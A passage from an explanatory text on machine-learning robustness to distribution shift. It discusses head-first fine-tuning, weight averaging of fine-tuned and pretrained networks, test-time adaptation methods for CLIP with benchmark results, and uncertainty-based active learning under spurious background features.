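| Whole network at once | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
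| Head first, then whole network | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Training the head first avoids the problem. The error is already zero when fine-tuning of the whole network begins, so the pretrained feature does not change.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared ways of adapting pretrained networks on ten datasets with distribution shifts. On average, fine-tuning the whole network gave about 2 percentage points higher accuracy on in-distribution data than training only the final layer (the head), but about 7 points lower accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Training the head first and then the whole network gave about 10 points higher out-of-distribution accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly higher in-distribution accuracy.

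Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022), instead averaged the weights of the original network, $\theta_0$, and the fine-tuned one, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The average can keep much of what each network does well because the second network started from the first. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. With CLIP, the method raised accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and also improved accuracy on ImageNet itself. The best value of $\alpha$ varies with the shift, though 0.5 was a good choice in many of the tests.

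Neither method requires advance knowledge of the shift, and the tests covered several kinds of natural shift. But both methods assume that the original network performs better on the new data than the fine-tuned one. If pretraining had already taught the network to associate cows with grass, protecting the pretrained features would also preserve that association.

### Adapting CLIP to the test images

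Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled images a network receives in use to adjust the network's predictions. It doesn't require a description of the shift beforehand, but it has to use the network's own outputs to determine which changes are improvements.

A common approach makes a model's predictions more certain. If CLIP gives "cow" a probability of 60% and "camel" 40%, an update might move these to 80% and 20%. This helps if the animal is a cow but reinforces the error if it is a camel.

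Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared 23 such methods in a shared codebase. Some adjust parts of the model or its text prompts, some store information from earlier test images, and some only combine predictions for altered views of the current image. The table shows some of the results. The natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the corruptions come from ImageNet-C.

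| Method | Original ImageNet | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 66.7% | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPS (shifts the text representation of each class) | 70.3% | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| DoTA (tracks class statistics over the test images) | 70.7% | 62.5% | 25.8% |
| ZERO (votes over altered views) | 68.9% | 60.9% | 23.0% |
| BATCLIP (adjusts the encoders) | 66.9% | 57.5% | 30.9% |
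| R-TPT (designed against adversarial attacks) | 68.7% | 59.6% | 4.5% |

TPS raised accuracy on the natural shifts by 5.8 points, the most of any method. It also raised accuracy on the original photos by 3.6 points, so a large part of the improvement was in general accuracy. BATCLIP was best on corruptions but made almost no difference on natural shifts. Seven of the 23 methods did worse on corruptions than CLIP without adaptation, including R-TPT, which improved accuracy on natural shifts. Huang and colleagues conclude that the best approach depends on the shift, as Jiang and Teney found for training methods.

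More optimisation explains only part of the gains. TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image, improved from 52.0% with one update step to 56.1% with 20, but took about 15 times as long. Using more altered views gave a similar gain, 3.8 points, with one step. On ImageNet-A, ZERO scored 56.1% without updating the model, by voting over the views on which CLIP was most confident.

The accuracy of test-time adaptation methods also depends on their settings. Changing the size of the update step moved accuracy by up to 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 points for TPS. A developer would need labelled images from the new distribution to find the best step size, but one attraction of test-time adaptation is that it does not require such labels.

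Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, studied how adaptation reinforces errors on corrupted images. When they used a standard method to make CLIP's predictions more certain, its accuracy on ImageNet-C was only 25.2%, and many of its wrong answers had a confidence above 95%. Their own method combines CLIP with DINOv2 and also rewards predictions spread evenly over the classes. They report a 4.8% improvement over the strongest comparable method.

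Rewarding predictions that are spread evenly across classes assumes that the classes are about equally common in the test data. This suits a benchmark with equal numbers of each class, but a wildlife camera might photograph one species nine times out of ten, and pushing the predictions towards equal shares would then introduce errors. A method that needs no labels from the test distribution can therefore still depend on knowing something about its mix of classes.

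### Adding and selecting data

More varied training data brought small gains on natural image shifts, but added examples can also teach a new shortcut, as the HANS sentence pairs did with BERT. The choice of examples therefore matters, especially when labels are expensive. In active learning, developers use the network to help choose which examples to label next, usually those on which it is least certain. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, explain why a spurious feature can make this strategy fail.

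Suppose a network computes $2.9b + 0.2s$ for the cow and camel photos, so that it almost ignores shape. It gives a cow on grass a 96% probability of being a cow, and a cow on sand a 94% probability of being a camel. The second answer is wrong but nearly as confident as the first, so selecting photos by uncertainty would hardly help to find the ones that could correct the network. With the earlier head, $2.9b + 2.2s$, the probability of "camel" for a cow on sand is only 67%, and selecting by uncertainty would find those photos easily. Active learning therefore works worst for the networks that depend most on the background.

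Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues average the model's uncertainty over all the pictures from each source, such as a country or a camera, and request labels for pictures from the sources with the highest averages. Taking equal numbers from every source could waste labels, because two neighbouring countries may supply similar mixtures of animals and backgrounds. The researchers report that their method achieved higher worst-group accuracy than the usual ways of selecting examples.

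The method does not require anyone to name the spurious feature, but the sources must differ in how often that feature appears with the label. If every camera recorded the same mixture of cows on grass and cows on sand, the averages would give no guidance. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues designed the method for changes in the proportions of existing groups and evaluated it by worst-group accuracy. This measure does not test whether the selected data also prepare a network for new kinds of scene.
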